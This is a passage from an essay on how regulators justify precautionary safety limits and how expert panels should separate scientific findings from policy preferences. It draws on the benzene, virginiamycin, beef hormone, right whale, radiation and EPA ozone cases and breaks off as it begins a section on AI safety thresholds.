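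OSHA didn't follow its own policy consistently. Under that policy, every exposure was dangerous and protection had to go as far as was feasible, so employers should have had to offer medical examinations to anyone exposed to benzene at work. OSHA required them only above 0.5 ppm, largely because it thought the small benefit below that level did not justify the cost. Stevens inferred from this that OSHA didn't believe the law required it to eliminate every risk.

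OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the limit at 1 ppm again, and this time it lasted. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in a magazine for workplace health specialists, reports that OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, and chose not to go lower only because industry could not feasibly meet a stricter limit. If that prediction was right, the limit that the Court had found unjustified was not strict enough.

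*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* of benzene estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. The range is wide because the three underlying studies give different estimates of the risk. The method also assumes that risk falls in proportion to exposure, which was one of the points the parties had disputed. Still, the ruling left workers with the old limit for years because OSHA's reasoning was incomplete, although nobody had shown that the old limit was safe.

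### Antibiotics in animal feed

The precautionary principle gives decision-makers more freedom under European law than OSHA had. As European courts apply it, the principle allows officials to act against a danger before science has established that the danger is real or how serious it is.

For years, farmers had added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors use closely related drugs to treat people, and some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect humans. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed, in effect setting a threshold of zero. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

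*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that Pfizer could point to the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin on the basis of a laboratory report, although the report stated that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use the related drugs. The committee agreed that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It said that a full risk assessment would have to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance passes from livestock, and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied only that the experiment brought no new information.

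The court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that officials may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" and must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. But they don't have to prove that the danger is real. They decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society, and may consider how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible.

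The court also set conditions for officials who overrule a scientific committee. They must carefully and impartially examine all the relevant aspects of the case, including the committee's reasoning, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). According to Segnana, they must also explain why they are disregarding the committee's opinion, giving reasons of at least the same scientific level as the committee's.

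These conditions would be worth copying into a reviewer's remit. They stop a minister from dismissing a panel's findings with a general remark about caution, but the minister can still accept every finding and impose a ban. The EU committee's statement that nobody could yet measure the transfer of resistance was a finding about evidence. Its conclusion that the data did not justify a ban also depended on how much evidence a ban needs, which was for the Council to decide.

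Pfizer's arguments about harm were similarly mixed. It said that Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace any that stopped working, and that resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that resistance was appearing worldwide and was virtually irreversible, that doctors benefit from having a choice of antibiotics, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients is a legitimate goal. Only Pfizer's first argument was mainly about evidence; in the others, it was asking the Council to care less about the harm if it happened.

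The court enforced its procedural conditions less strictly than their wording suggests. The scientific committee had dismissed the rat experiment without giving reasons, and the only other committee to examine it was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The court still let the Council rely on the experiment. It considered the circumstances exceptional because officials were already well informed. For another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, the Council had not consulted the scientific committee, and the court accepted evidence about related drugs instead. The court upheld both bans before it, although neither had the full scientific advice it said was normally necessary.

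Segnana still thinks the court's approach is correct, because scientists should not decide which uncertain risks society accepts. The court wrote, "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority."

### Hormones in beef

The WTO faced a harder version of the problem, because its judges had to assess one government's caution on behalf of other governments whose farmers were losing sales. The European Community (EC), the EU's name in trade matters at the time, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The FAO/WHO experts considered the residues harmless if farmers used the hormones properly. Under the WTO agreement described in the first section, the EC could choose a stricter level of protection than the experts had in mind, but it had to base the ban on a risk assessment.

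In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EC had not done so. The next year the United States and Canada got permission to put extra duties on European goods, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre. The EC received the results of seventeen new studies, and its scientific committee issued opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002. In 2003 the EC adopted a new version of the ban, permanent for oestradiol and provisional for five other hormones, and argued that the sanctions should end.

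A WTO panel heard from scientists, weighed their opinions against the EC's evidence and ruled that the new ban still broke the rules. In *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body reversed that ruling because the panel had in effect decided for itself which scientists were right. The panel should have asked whether the EC's assessment rested on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. A panel should identify the science a government relied on and check that it came from a qualified and respected source, which may hold a minority view. It should then ask whether the government's conclusions follow from that science and are enough to justify the measure.

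WTO (2008), a news item on the meeting that followed, reports the EC's view that panels should also take genuine uncertainty seriously, especially when new evidence casts doubt on an earlier assessment. The Appellate Body had also objected to two of the panel's scientists because they had worked on the FAO/WHO assessments that the EC was disputing. Scientists who helped write an assessment often know the evidence best, but they are poorly placed to judge whether new research has made it outdated.

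The Appellate Body overturned a finding that the continued sanctions were illegal, but it said it could not complete the analysis and so never decided whether the new ban was lawful. The EC and the United States settled the dispute in 2009 by agreeing to a larger import quota for hormone-free beef, and the ban stayed in place.

"Respectable" is a low bar, but the question about coherence keeps the test from being empty, even if a government can nearly always find some qualified scientist who shares its worries. For example, a respected toxicologist might publish the cell experiments behind the 0.05 mg/kg limit, but have used concentrations a thousand times higher than any found in the blood of people who eat 0.5 mg/kg. Even if the experiments were excellent, they would not support the conclusion that people are in danger at 0.5, and reviewers could say so without judging how cautious the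 minister should be.

### Right whales and lobster lines

North Atlantic right whales, of which only a few hundred remain, can die after getting caught in the ropes that connect lobster traps to buoys. Under the Endangered Species Act, the US fisheries service (NMFS) must write a "biological opinion" before it licenses a fishery in federal waters. The opinion must use the best scientific data available to assess whether the fishery is likely to jeopardize a protected species. In 2021 NMFS allowed the lobster fishery to continue under a plan to cut whale deaths and serious injuries to almost none over ten years.

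To decide how much the fishery had to change, NMFS needed to know how many whales the fishery was killing. Observers see only some of the dead whales, and often can't tell where the rope on an entangled whale came from. Where the data left a choice, NMFS gave the whales "the benefit of the doubt", which it believed Congress had intended. According to ELR's *Maine Lobstermen's Ass'n v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), a law reporter's summary, the lobstermen argued that this and other scientific errors had led NMFS to overestimate the harm.

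The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with them in 2023. Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, framed the question as how NMFS must, or may, treat uncertainty when deciding whether a fishery is likely to jeopardize a species. The court held that the Act did not permit NMFS to favour the whales by relying on "worst-case scenarios or pessimistic assumptions" (quoted in the Climate Litigation Database). It cancelled the biological opinion for the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries, and returned the first set of fishing restrictions to NMFS for reconsideration without striking them down (U.S. Court of Appeals, 2023).

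This seems to contradict the benzene ruling, which allowed cautious assumptions. Part of the explanation is the wording of the two laws. OSHA's law required it to choose the standard that "most adequately assures" workers' health as far as feasible, while the passage that bound NMFS required a prediction. The rulings also concern different uses of caution. If NMFS thought that ten whale deaths a decade were likely and forty were barely possible, it could report both figures, and a decision-maker with the legal power could plan for forty. Reporting forty as the number to expect would be like a fisheries scientist quietly lowering the overfishing limit before the council applied its own *P*\*.

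*Turning Tides*, a law-journal article critical of the ruling, argues that the decision restricts how far biological opinions can protect endangered species and rules out predictive models for judging whether a species is in jeopardy. The second claim looks too strong, since a model can estimate what is likely as well as what is conceivable. But there is a real danger that a fishery will now treat the number of documented deaths as the best estimate. If many whales die unseen, that number is too low and favours the fishery, just as a worst-case number favours the whales.

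Congress had already chosen between them in December 2022, when it postponed further lobster restrictions until the end of 2028. Voters could see who made that decision, even if they disagreed with it. They could not have seen this if the same preference had been built into a scientist's estimate of whale deaths.

### Low doses of radiation

The dispute over low doses of radiation is about the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which underlies many safety limits. It assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Americans receive about 3 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year from natural sources. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the extra dose a nuclear plant may give a member of the public to 1 mSv a year. It also requires plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), a rule that makes sense only if doses below the limit still do some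 harm.

In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence, much of it from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, and supported the linear model. The committee estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer as a result, and about 42 would develop it from other causes. Under the linear model, the risk from 1 mSv is therefore about one in 10,000.

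Nobody can check that last figure directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting one extra cancer in 100 people at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 38,000 people who received the 100 mSv dose and as many who did not. At 10 mSv, the model predicts one extra cancer in 1,000, and they would need about 3.8 million people in each group. Even then, small differences in smoking between the groups could hide the effect or imitate it. This is why Weinberg used low-dose radiation as one of his examples of a trans-scientific question.

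Scientists who reject the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA and that the body removes many damaged cells, so small doses might do less harm than the line predicts, or none. The French academies of science and medicine made this case in 2005. But a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, including among workers with total doses below 100 mSv. This is evidence against a threshold near 100 mSv, but it doesn't establish the effect of a 1 mSv dose. In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected three petitions to abandon the model, concluding that the petitioners had not presented enough evidence to replace it.

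President Trump signed two relevant executive orders on 23 May 2025. In the first, on reforming the commission, he wrote that no-threshold models lack a sound scientific basis and lead to irrational results, such as protecting people from radiation below naturally occurring levels. He told the commission to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to look at fixed dose limits instead. The order gave the commission nine months to propose new rules and eighteen to finish them, so the final rules are due in late November 2026.

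Reviewers can assess the claim about a sound scientific basis, and it would probably fail the tests in the benzene and hormones cases. Those tests are whether reputable scientists support an assumption and whether the conclusion follows from it, and a committee of specialists supported this assumption after a long review. The comparison with natural radiation isn't evidence against the model, because natural radiation may also cause some cancers. People may reasonably object to a small extra risk from a power station even though they already live with a larger one from rocks and cosmic rays.

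None of this means that 1 mSv is the right limit. The government could keep the linear model and still relax the limit by stating that it accepts more risk. For example, raising the limit to 5 mSv would mean accepting a cancer risk of about five in 10,000, instead of one in 10,000, for each year someone spends at the limit. That would resemble a fisheries council voting for a higher *P*\*. If the commission instead adopts a threshold model because it wants a looser limit, it will have settled a question of acceptable risk by changing the scientific model.

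The second order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directs federal agencies to be open about uncertainty and to publish the data and models behind important decisions, which would help any reviewer. It also directs them to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent, and cites the right whale case as an example of what to avoid. Scientists can judge whether an assumption is highly unlikely, but they can't judge whether it is overly precautionary until someone has told them how much precaution is wanted.

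### Whether precaution forbids every option

In his first order, Trump also complained that the commission had ignored the costs of its caution. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed a general form of that complaint in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He objected to the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which regulators must act whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is thin and the cost is high. He considered weak versions, which only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, sensible but not very interesting.

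Sunstein objected that regulation can also cause serious harm. Strict rules on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal, which pollutes the air. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. The strong precautionary principle therefore forbids nuclear power, the rules that would restrict it, and doing nothing. Sunstein thought people find guidance in the principle only because they overlook some dangers, such as those that are less vivid or seem natural.

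In the antibiotics case, feed additives were said to prevent certain animal diseases as well as speed up growth, according to Times Higher Education. If a ban makes more animals sick, vets may prescribe more antibiotics, which could itself encourage resistance, and a decision-maker who looks only at the feed will miss this effect.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the principle as a template whose users must specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it is necessary, and what the remedy is. He also requires proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a measure must not also forbid it because of its side effects. Efficiency means that decision-makers should prefer the least costly of the measures that pass the consistency test.

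Two uses of the additive show how this works under a rule that officials must act whenever there is a scientifically plausible way for something to cause serious harm. The cell results are assumed to meet that standard.

If the additive is a dye, the rule supports a ban. It does not also forbid the ban, because the ban leaves people with paler sweets, which could not plausibly do serious harm.

If the additive is a preservative, banning it would expose people to food poisoning, a well-documented danger. The rule then forbids both selling the additive and banning it, so it can't justify either. The minister could demand stronger evidence before acting, such as harm in living animals. The cell results would then not be enough, and the preservative would stay on sale. Or the minister could look for a narrower measure, perhaps banning the preservative only in foods that keep safely in a refrigerator.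 If a lower dose would protect people just as well as a ban, with fewer drawbacks, efficiency would favour the lower dose.

Steel's reply addresses the charge that the principle always contradicts itself, but somebody still has to judge how much evidence and how serious a harm to require, and different choices can lead to different measures. The expected-cost rule would settle the matter in a single calculation, but it needs probabilities that usually nobody can supply for an effect seen only in cells. With Steel's approach, once a minister has stated a version of the principle, reviewers can check whether it also rules out the minister's own measure.

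### A working test

A reviewer can therefore reject a precautionary threshold for defects in its justification, and the cases suggest what counts as one.

A precautionary threshold is defective if there is no plausible route from the activity to the harm. The standard of plausibility has to be low, or the reviewer will demand proof, which precaution is meant to do without. In the antibiotics case, studies showing that resistance could pass from animals to people were enough, even though nobody knew how often it happened. For the additive, the reviewer would ask whether the chemical reaches the relevant cells in a living person at roughly the concentrations that affected them in the dish, and whether that kind of reaction can lead to disease. A panel that finds the route implausible should say which step fails, so that other scientists can check it.

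Reviewers can also reject a threshold because of an error in its derivation. If the ministry says that 0.05 keeps blood levels below those that affected the cells, but its own figures give 0.2 as the limit that does this, then 0.05 is unjustified as it stands. The same applies if the ministry has presented a worst case as the expected case, used wrong exposure figures, or multiplied several cautious numbers and claimed only 95% confidence for the result. Multiplying cautious numbers is not an error if the minister has openly asked for more than 95% confidence.

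The remaining defect is that a threshold conflicts with its stated goal, whether a minister or a law set that goal. OSHA pursued zero risk under a law that required safe workplaces, and NMFS used pessimistic estimates under a law that required it to assess what was likely. A measure also conflicts with its goal if it increases the danger it is meant to reduce, as a feed ban would if it led vets to prescribe enough extra antibiotics.

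Other complaints about the 0.05 limit may be good reasons for the minister to think again, but they don't show that it is unjustified:

| Complaint | Why it is not enough | What reviewers can report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown harm in an animal | Precaution covers unproven harm | Which experiment would confirm or exclude the effect |
| Most toxicologists doubt the effect | A minority may have sound evidence | Where the two groups disagree, and why |
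| The assumptions are cautious | The minister may want caution | The limit under less cautious assumptions |
| The limit costs too much | The minister decides what safety is worth | The risk at several less costly limits |
| Other countries allow 0.5 | They may accept more risk | Whether they had the same evidence |
| People get more of it from natural sources | The natural amount may also do harm | The natural dose and its estimated risk |

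Some of these complaints become relevant if the goal covers them. If the minister has promised a limit whose benefits exceed its costs, economists can check whether 0.05 meets that promise, though toxicologists probably can't. If the ministry has promised to treat similar additives alike, a much looser limit for a similar dye is evidence of a conflict with that promise.

The case for a precautionary threshold can also weaken over time. The Council described its antibiotics ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. A minister who cuts the limit to 0.05 "while research continues" has made a similar promise, and reviewers can ask what research the ministry has commissioned. If nobody has run the obvious animal study after ten years, reviewers may fairly report that the original justification no longer matches what the ministry is doing, though they could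 not conclude from this that the additive is safe.

Reviewers should also say what ought to happen while the decision-maker repairs a defect. The benzene ruling restored a limit ten times as high, but the judges in the whale case left the existing fishing restrictions in force while NMFS reconsidered them. If the panel finds that 0.05 does not follow from the cell results, 0.5 may still be unsafe, because toxicologists derived it before anyone knew about those results. The panel can tell the minister whether the derivation of 0.5 is still sound, and the minister can then choose the interim limit.

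## Reporting a review and answering it

A minister can choose a limit sensibly only if the panel's report separates what the panel found from what its members would prefer. Panels often blur the two unintentionally. "The limit needs to come down" could mean that people are falling ill at the present limit, or that the panel thinks people deserve more protection. In the United States, a dispute over 0.005 parts per million of ozone reached a federal appeals court, where the judges couldn't work out which of these the expert panel had meant.

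### The ozone limit

Ozone, the main constituent of smog, can reduce lung function and make asthma worse. The Clean Air Act requires the Administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court has interpreted "requisite" as sufficient but not more than necessary, and has ruled that the Administrator may not consider cost. Neither Congress nor the Court specified how much risk may remain. This omission matters more because EPA's scientists could not establish a safe level of ozone.

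In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), a group of outside scientists. The EPA Administrator appoints its seven members, and a larger panel of specialists joins them for each pollutant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (2008), these panels worked quietly for nearly thirty years. They reviewed EPA staff's summaries of the science and the policy options and asked for revisions. Once satisfied, they sent a "closure letter" confirming that the documents were an adequate scientific basis for a decision. The Administrator then set the numerical standard, so the panels' role was fairly close to an evidence review.

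The arrangement broke down in 2006, when Administrator Stephen Johnson declined to tighten the annual limit for fine particles. CASAC objected in writing to both his proposal and his final decision, which it had never done before. It told him that his decision did not provide an adequate margin of safety, a judgment that the Act leaves to the Administrator.

A month later, the 23 members of the ozone panel unanimously told Johnson that there was "no scientific justification" for keeping the existing limit of 0.08 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. Rounding made that limit 0.084 ppm in practice. The panel recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm. In March 2007 the members wrote again, citing "overwhelming scientific evidence" for a limit no higher than 0.070 ppm.

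The evidence was strong at 0.080 ppm, where experiments had found coughing, chest pain and reduced lung function in healthy adults who exercised. Below that, much depended on two small studies by William Adams of the University of California at Davis. In each, thirty volunteers breathed ozone at several concentrations, including 0.08 and 0.06 ppm but none in between. At 0.06, no more than six of them lost 10% or more of their lung function, a loss that EPA considers harmful to people with asthma. One CASAC adviser called the amount of data "pitiful", and another suggested that the losses might be normal variation. Studies of whole populations linked ozone at still lower levels to hospital visits and deaths, but EPA doubted that it could separate ozone's effects at those levels from those of other pollutants.

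Even the choice of statistical method meant weighing the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real effect. Adams found no significant average effect at 0.06, but EPA's staff found one when they reanalysed the data from one of his studies. According to McGarity (2015), in *Science and Policy in Setting National Ambient Air Quality Standards*, the staff explained that Adams had used a technique that guards against false alarms and may have made him more likely to miss a real effect.

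In March 2008 Johnson set the limit at 0.075. He reasoned that a lower limit would help significantly only if health risks continued well below the levels tested in the main experiments, and if ozone caused the illnesses in the population studies. He was "not prepared to make these assumptions". He said that CASAC's recommendation seemed to mix science with policy.

The panel protested in a letter of 7 April. In *Statement of Roger O. McClellan* (2008), his testimony to a congressional committee the following month, McClellan complained that the panel was calling for a still lower limit and had again failed to separate its members' reading of the science from their policy preferences. McClellan had chaired CASAC from 1988 to 1992 and led the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology from 1988 to 1999. He pointed out that Congress had created an advisory committee, not a "Clean Air Standard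 Setting Committee", and thought Johnson could lawfully have kept the limit at 0.08.

### What the court could not tell

Several states and environmental groups sued because they thought 0.075 was too lax, while Mississippi and several industry groups thought it was too strict and sued as well. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to the health limit in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

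The Act lets EPA depart from CASAC's advice if it explains any important difference. The judges held that the explanation required depends on the kind of advice. If EPA disputes the committee's science, it has to give a sound scientific reason. If it accepts the science but wants a different level of protection, it may give policy reasons, which courts review much more leniently. It can also accept that an effect occurs but argue that it is too mild to count as harm.

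EPA had not given a specific scientific reason for doubting that people would be harmed at 0.070. It had said only that the evidence was increasingly uncertain below 0.075. The judges said that this would have been unacceptable if CASAC had concluded on scientific grounds that harm was likely at 0.070, but they were "unable to determine" whether it had. CASAC never explained whether it expected people to fall ill at 0.070 or considered that level suitably protective given the uncertainty. It had also acknowledged uncertainty about what level would protect people fully. The judges assumed that the disagreement was about policy and deferred to EPA.

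The Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus argued in *NAAQS* (2013) that EPA won only by "the thinnest of margins". In 2009 the same court had found that EPA failed in its duty to explain adequately why it rejected CASAC's advice on fine particles.

A fair objection is that the court expected the committee to draw a distinction nobody had asked it to draw. The Act requires CASAC to "recommend" new limits and revisions "as may be appropriate". Scientists cannot recommend a limit with an adequate margin of safety without some view of what is adequate, and the Act doesn't require them to label that view. EPA suspected that the advice mixed science with policy judgment and could have asked the panel what it expected to happen at 0.070. But if the judges had treated every recommended number as a scientific finding, a panel could have set the level of protection just by recommending a number. The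 objection therefore applies more to the committee's instructions than to the ruling.

In The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels*, the Rutgers law professor Craig Oren agreed that accountable officials should make the policy decision, because scientists' values are no more valid than anyone else's. But he found EPA's explanation unreasonable, since specialists had known for decades that air pollutants have no risk-free level. He suspected that EPA really wanted to put off deciding which low-level effects count as harm. He asked whether a few seconds of coughing should count, or shortness of breath in one in a thousand of America's 25 million asthmatics (25,000 people). Medical knowledge alone doesn't settle whether a limit should protect those people.

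Lisa Jackson, who succeeded Johnson as Administrator in 2009, reconsidered the limit using the same scientific record, which provided a rare test of how much the number depended on policy. Her account of the science followed his almost word for word, according to McGarity, but she proposed a range of 0.060 to 0.070 and later drafted a limit of 0.065. She gave more weight to the variation among volunteers, and to the fact that most experiments had used healthy adults, who are probably less sensitive than children with asthma. She was also more willing to act on risks that nobody had precisely identified. In 2011 President Obama told her to withdraw the proposal and leave the question to EPA's next regular review.

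### Rewriting the advice

Reviewers can test a sentence by asking whether someone who accepts the same facts but tolerates more risk could reject it. "Six of thirty volunteers lost a tenth of their lung function" passes because its truth doesn't depend on how much risk a person tolerates. CASAC's statement that the limit "needs to be substantially reduced to be protective" fails. Sentences that use words such as "safe", "adequate", "protective" and "justified" usually fail unless the report names the goal those words refer to. Reviewers can fix these sentences by adding the goal as a condition, as in "If you want to prevent this effect in 99% of children, the limit must be below this level."

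The ozone panel's advice could have taken that form. The version below is an illustration, not a summary of anything the committee wrote, and its statements of confidence are invented. The numbers of children are real estimates from EPA's 2007 proposal, as reported by McGarity. They are based on air measurements from 2002, when ozone levels were high.

1. At 0.080 ppm, we are almost certain that some healthy adults lose lung function when they exercise.
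2. At 0.070, we think it about 80% likely that some children with asthma suffer harmful effects. Adams did not test this level. We are inferring from his results on either side of it and from the population studies.
3. At 0.060, we think such effects are about as likely as not. The experimental evidence comes from a few volunteers, and three of us believe that they showed only normal variation.
4. The table shows how many children would still breathe air above each of these levels at least once under two possible limits.

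| Limit | Children above 0.080 | Children above 0.070 | Children above 0.060 | Children losing lung function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.074 | 60,000 | 770,000 | 4,550,000 | 340,000 |
| 0.064 | 0 | 30,000 | 950,000 | 180,000 |

5. If your goal is to keep 99% of children below 0.080, a limit of 0.074 is enough. If your goal is to keep 99% below 0.070, you need a limit closer to 0.064. If your goal is to keep 99% below 0.060, neither limit achieves it.
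6. Most of us would choose the second goal. This is our preference, and our scientific training gives it no special weight.

The percentages in item 5 are based on EPA's estimate that the 4,550,000 children in the table were about 25% of all school-age children, which implies a total of around 18 million. The 770,000 are therefore about 4% of the total, too many for the second goal, while the 30,000 are less than 0.2%. A real letter would add a row for 0.070, the panel's ceiling.

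If Johnson had been given item 2, he could not have relied on a general remark about uncertainty. He would have had to explain why he thought 80% was too high, argue that the effects were too mild to matter, or say that he accepted them. His published reasoning suggests that he accepted them. He noted that 0.075 would practically eliminate exposures above 0.080 for the vast majority of people at risk, and would substantially reduce or eliminate those above 0.070. That is roughly the first goal in item 5. Jackson also considered how many children would breathe more than 0.060. Someone comparing the two Administrators could see that they had chosen different goals, and could argue about those goals instead of about who respected the science.

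Conditional advice can suggest more knowledge than anyone has, because its figures look precise. CASAC warned EPA that such estimates are only as good as their inputs, and they can change a lot. During the review that led to the 1997 limit, EPA first estimated that a limit of 0.08 would leave a million cases of moderately reduced lung function in children who spent time outdoors. By the final rule, it expected only 931,000 such cases even under the older, looser limit. McGarity regards this as a reason not to rely heavily on single estimates. The panel should therefore give ranges where it can, and say which assumptions would change the order of the options. It must also choose which goals to list, and leaving out the first would make 0.074 look indefensible.

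The table can also help readers find weak arguments on either side. Jackson said that going from 0.074 to 0.064 would reduce exposure and risk as much as going from 0.084 to 0.074. EPA estimated that 610,000 children would lose lung function at 0.084, 270,000 fewer at 0.074, and a further 160,000 fewer at 0.064. Her comparison therefore does not hold for this effect, though going to 0.064 might still be worthwhile.

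### The science charade

Agencies sometimes blur the line between science and policy deliberately. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) called it a "science charade" to exaggerate how much science contributed to a limit in order to avoid accountability for the policy choices behind it. The practice works because science can answer only part of the question of where to set a limit, and usually only experts can tell which part. For example, an agency might openly choose a goal of one case in a million, then present the concentration that meets it as a calculation, without mentioning the assumptions used to extrapolate from high doses in mice to low doses in people. Anyone who objects to that concentration then appears to be disputing a measurement.

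Wagner thought agencies did this partly because it was a rational response to legal, political and institutional pressures, though she found that some cases were unintentional and others premeditated. Courts provide one of the clearest motives. According to the summary of her argument in *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad 2003), judges had overturned rules that agencies openly based on policy, but tended to defer to technical expertise. The summary repeats her example of an earlier ozone limit. In 1979 EPA published fifteen pages of dense scientific justification for the limit, although the science could only narrow the choice to a wide range. Douglas Costle, then the Administrator, later conceded that the choice "was a value judgment".

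One of his successors, Carol Browner, repeatedly told Congress in hearings that her proposed air standards merely reflected "the science", according to Resources' *What the Science Says*. Her opponents replied by quoting scientists who disagreed, including some members of CASAC. The charade predictably leads to such disputes, because once an official claims that science dictated the limit, anyone who dislikes the limit has a reason to attack the science. Wagner also blamed the charade for long delays, as experts argued over questions that more data could not settle, and for shutting the public out of choices it was entitled to make.

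Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, accepted that the charade was common but said that agencies and campaigners may also do the opposite, exaggerating the limits of science so that they can decide on policy grounds. For example, an agency might keep a customary safety factor for differences between animals and people after measurements have made it unnecessary. His industry had an interest in replacing such factors, and he mostly accused people who wanted stricter rules. But exaggerating uncertainty can also justify a looser rule. Johnson cited uncertainty as his reason for not going below 0.075, and never said how uncertain he was about harm at 0.070.

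Wagner wanted the law to require agencies to separate science from policy, and courts to check whether they had done so accurately. The ozone ruling partly does this, but it gives a panel that wants a strict limit a reason to present its preference as a finding, because a finding that harm is likely binds EPA more tightly than a recommendation does. Requiring the panel to publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any dissent would make that harder to do, because a claim of 80% confidence without reasons would look weak to other scientists and to judges.

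### What the decision-maker owes in reply

A decision-maker who departs from a panel's advice should say which part of it they reject. Suppose the additive panel has reported that 0.1 mg/kg would meet the minister's goal of one case in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and that the existing limit of 0.5 has only a 69% chance of meeting it. The minister decides to keep 0.5 and could publish either of these explanations:

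- "The evidence at low doses remains uncertain. Having considered the panel's advice carefully, I have concluded that 0.5 strikes the right balance."
- "I accept the panel's estimates. I am keeping the limit at 0.5 although there is about a 31% chance that it misses my goal, because the additive prevents food poisoning and nothing else does so as well."

The first could accompany almost any limit and gives critics nothing to check. With the second, they can dispute whether a 31% chance is tolerable and whether the additive is really irreplaceable. The second is also harder to write, since the minister has to admit to lowering the confidence level the panel was told to aim for.

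If the minister disputes the 69%, the reason should be scientific, not a matter of policy. The minister should identify the study or assumption at fault and give the figure the minister's own scientists would use instead. The court in the Pfizer case similarly required reasons of the same scientific standard as the committee's. The panel should then have a chance to respond before the decision is final. The Clean Air Act helps with this by requiring EPA to explain any important departure when it proposes a limit and again when it adopts one.

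The D.C. Circuit also enforced a duty to state the goal. EPA sets a second ozone limit to protect crops and other plants, which are harmed by exposure that builds up over a season. CASAC and EPA's staff both recommended a seasonal measure. CASAC proposed a value between 7 and 15 ppm-hours, and the staff would have allowed up to 21. Johnson instead made the plant limit identical to the health limit. He justified this by finding that it gave about the same protection as 21, the loosest recommended value and the only one he compared it with. The court sent the decision back because EPA had never said how much protection plants needed, or why 21 would provide it. It left the limit in force meanwhile because removing it would have left plants worse off.

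A reply should also give the decision-maker's real reasons. In his published explanation for the plant limit, Johnson cited scientific uncertainty and the doubtful benefits of a separate measure. But the Congressional Research Service reports that he rejected the committee's advice after the White House intervened. An elected president may well be entitled to influence such a decision. If so, the reply should include his role and his reasons, so that voters know whom to hold responsible and CASAC's members don't spend another five years answering an objection that didn't determine the decision.

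The timing of a review affects whether it works. In December 2006 EPA changed its procedure so that CASAC would no longer approve the staff's policy paper, but would comment on it at the same time as the public. Political appointees would help choose the studies for review at the start. EPA said this would speed up reviews, which regularly overran their five-year deadline. The change also let officials influence the evidence before the scientists saw it.

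### When a panel votes

Some agencies ask for even more condensed advice. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, often has outside experts vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but its officials may decide otherwise. How often they do so is not a reliable measure of how much the agency respects science.

Such a count can mislead. Suppose all ten members of a panel agree that a drug extends patients' lives by about four months and causes fatal bleeding in one patient in 200. Six vote for approval, four vote against, and the agency refuses. The refusal would count as overruling the scientists, although nobody disagreed about a fact. If the agency had instead approved the drug because its staff wrongly believed the bleeding risk was one in 2,000, the approval would count as agreement.

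The direction of the disagreements is also hard to interpret. An agency that is usually stricter than its panels might be more cautious than they are, or it might have seen safety data that arrived after the vote. The rate of disagreement also depends on which drugs go to a panel. If the agency refers only the hardest cases, we should expect frequent disagreement even if officials take the advice seriously. To learn more, researchers would have to read the reasons on both sides and classify each disagreement as being about evidence or about acceptable risk. Three judges could not do this for the ozone decision, even though they had the whole record.

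One solution is to replace panels' votes on approval with votes on narrower questions, such as whether the trial shows that the drug extends life, or whether the true bleeding risk could be as high as one in 100. Members could still explain what they would do in the agency's place, but nobody would report a tally of those opinions as a scientific result.

The drawback of giving up the panel's vote is that a vote against approval is easier for the public to understand, and more embarrassing for an agency to ignore, than ten careful answers about bleeding rates. Officials who wanted to approve a dangerous drug might prefer the answers. An agency that gives up the vote should therefore have to publish the panel's answers before it decides and reply to each one it rejects.

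## Who sets AI safety thresholds and what reviewers are asked

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set their own safety thresholds, judge whether a model has reached them, and choose which outsiders check that judgment. Some governments and some of these companies want outsiders to have a larger role, but that role could range from running a few tests to blocking a release.

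### Why AI thresholds measure ability

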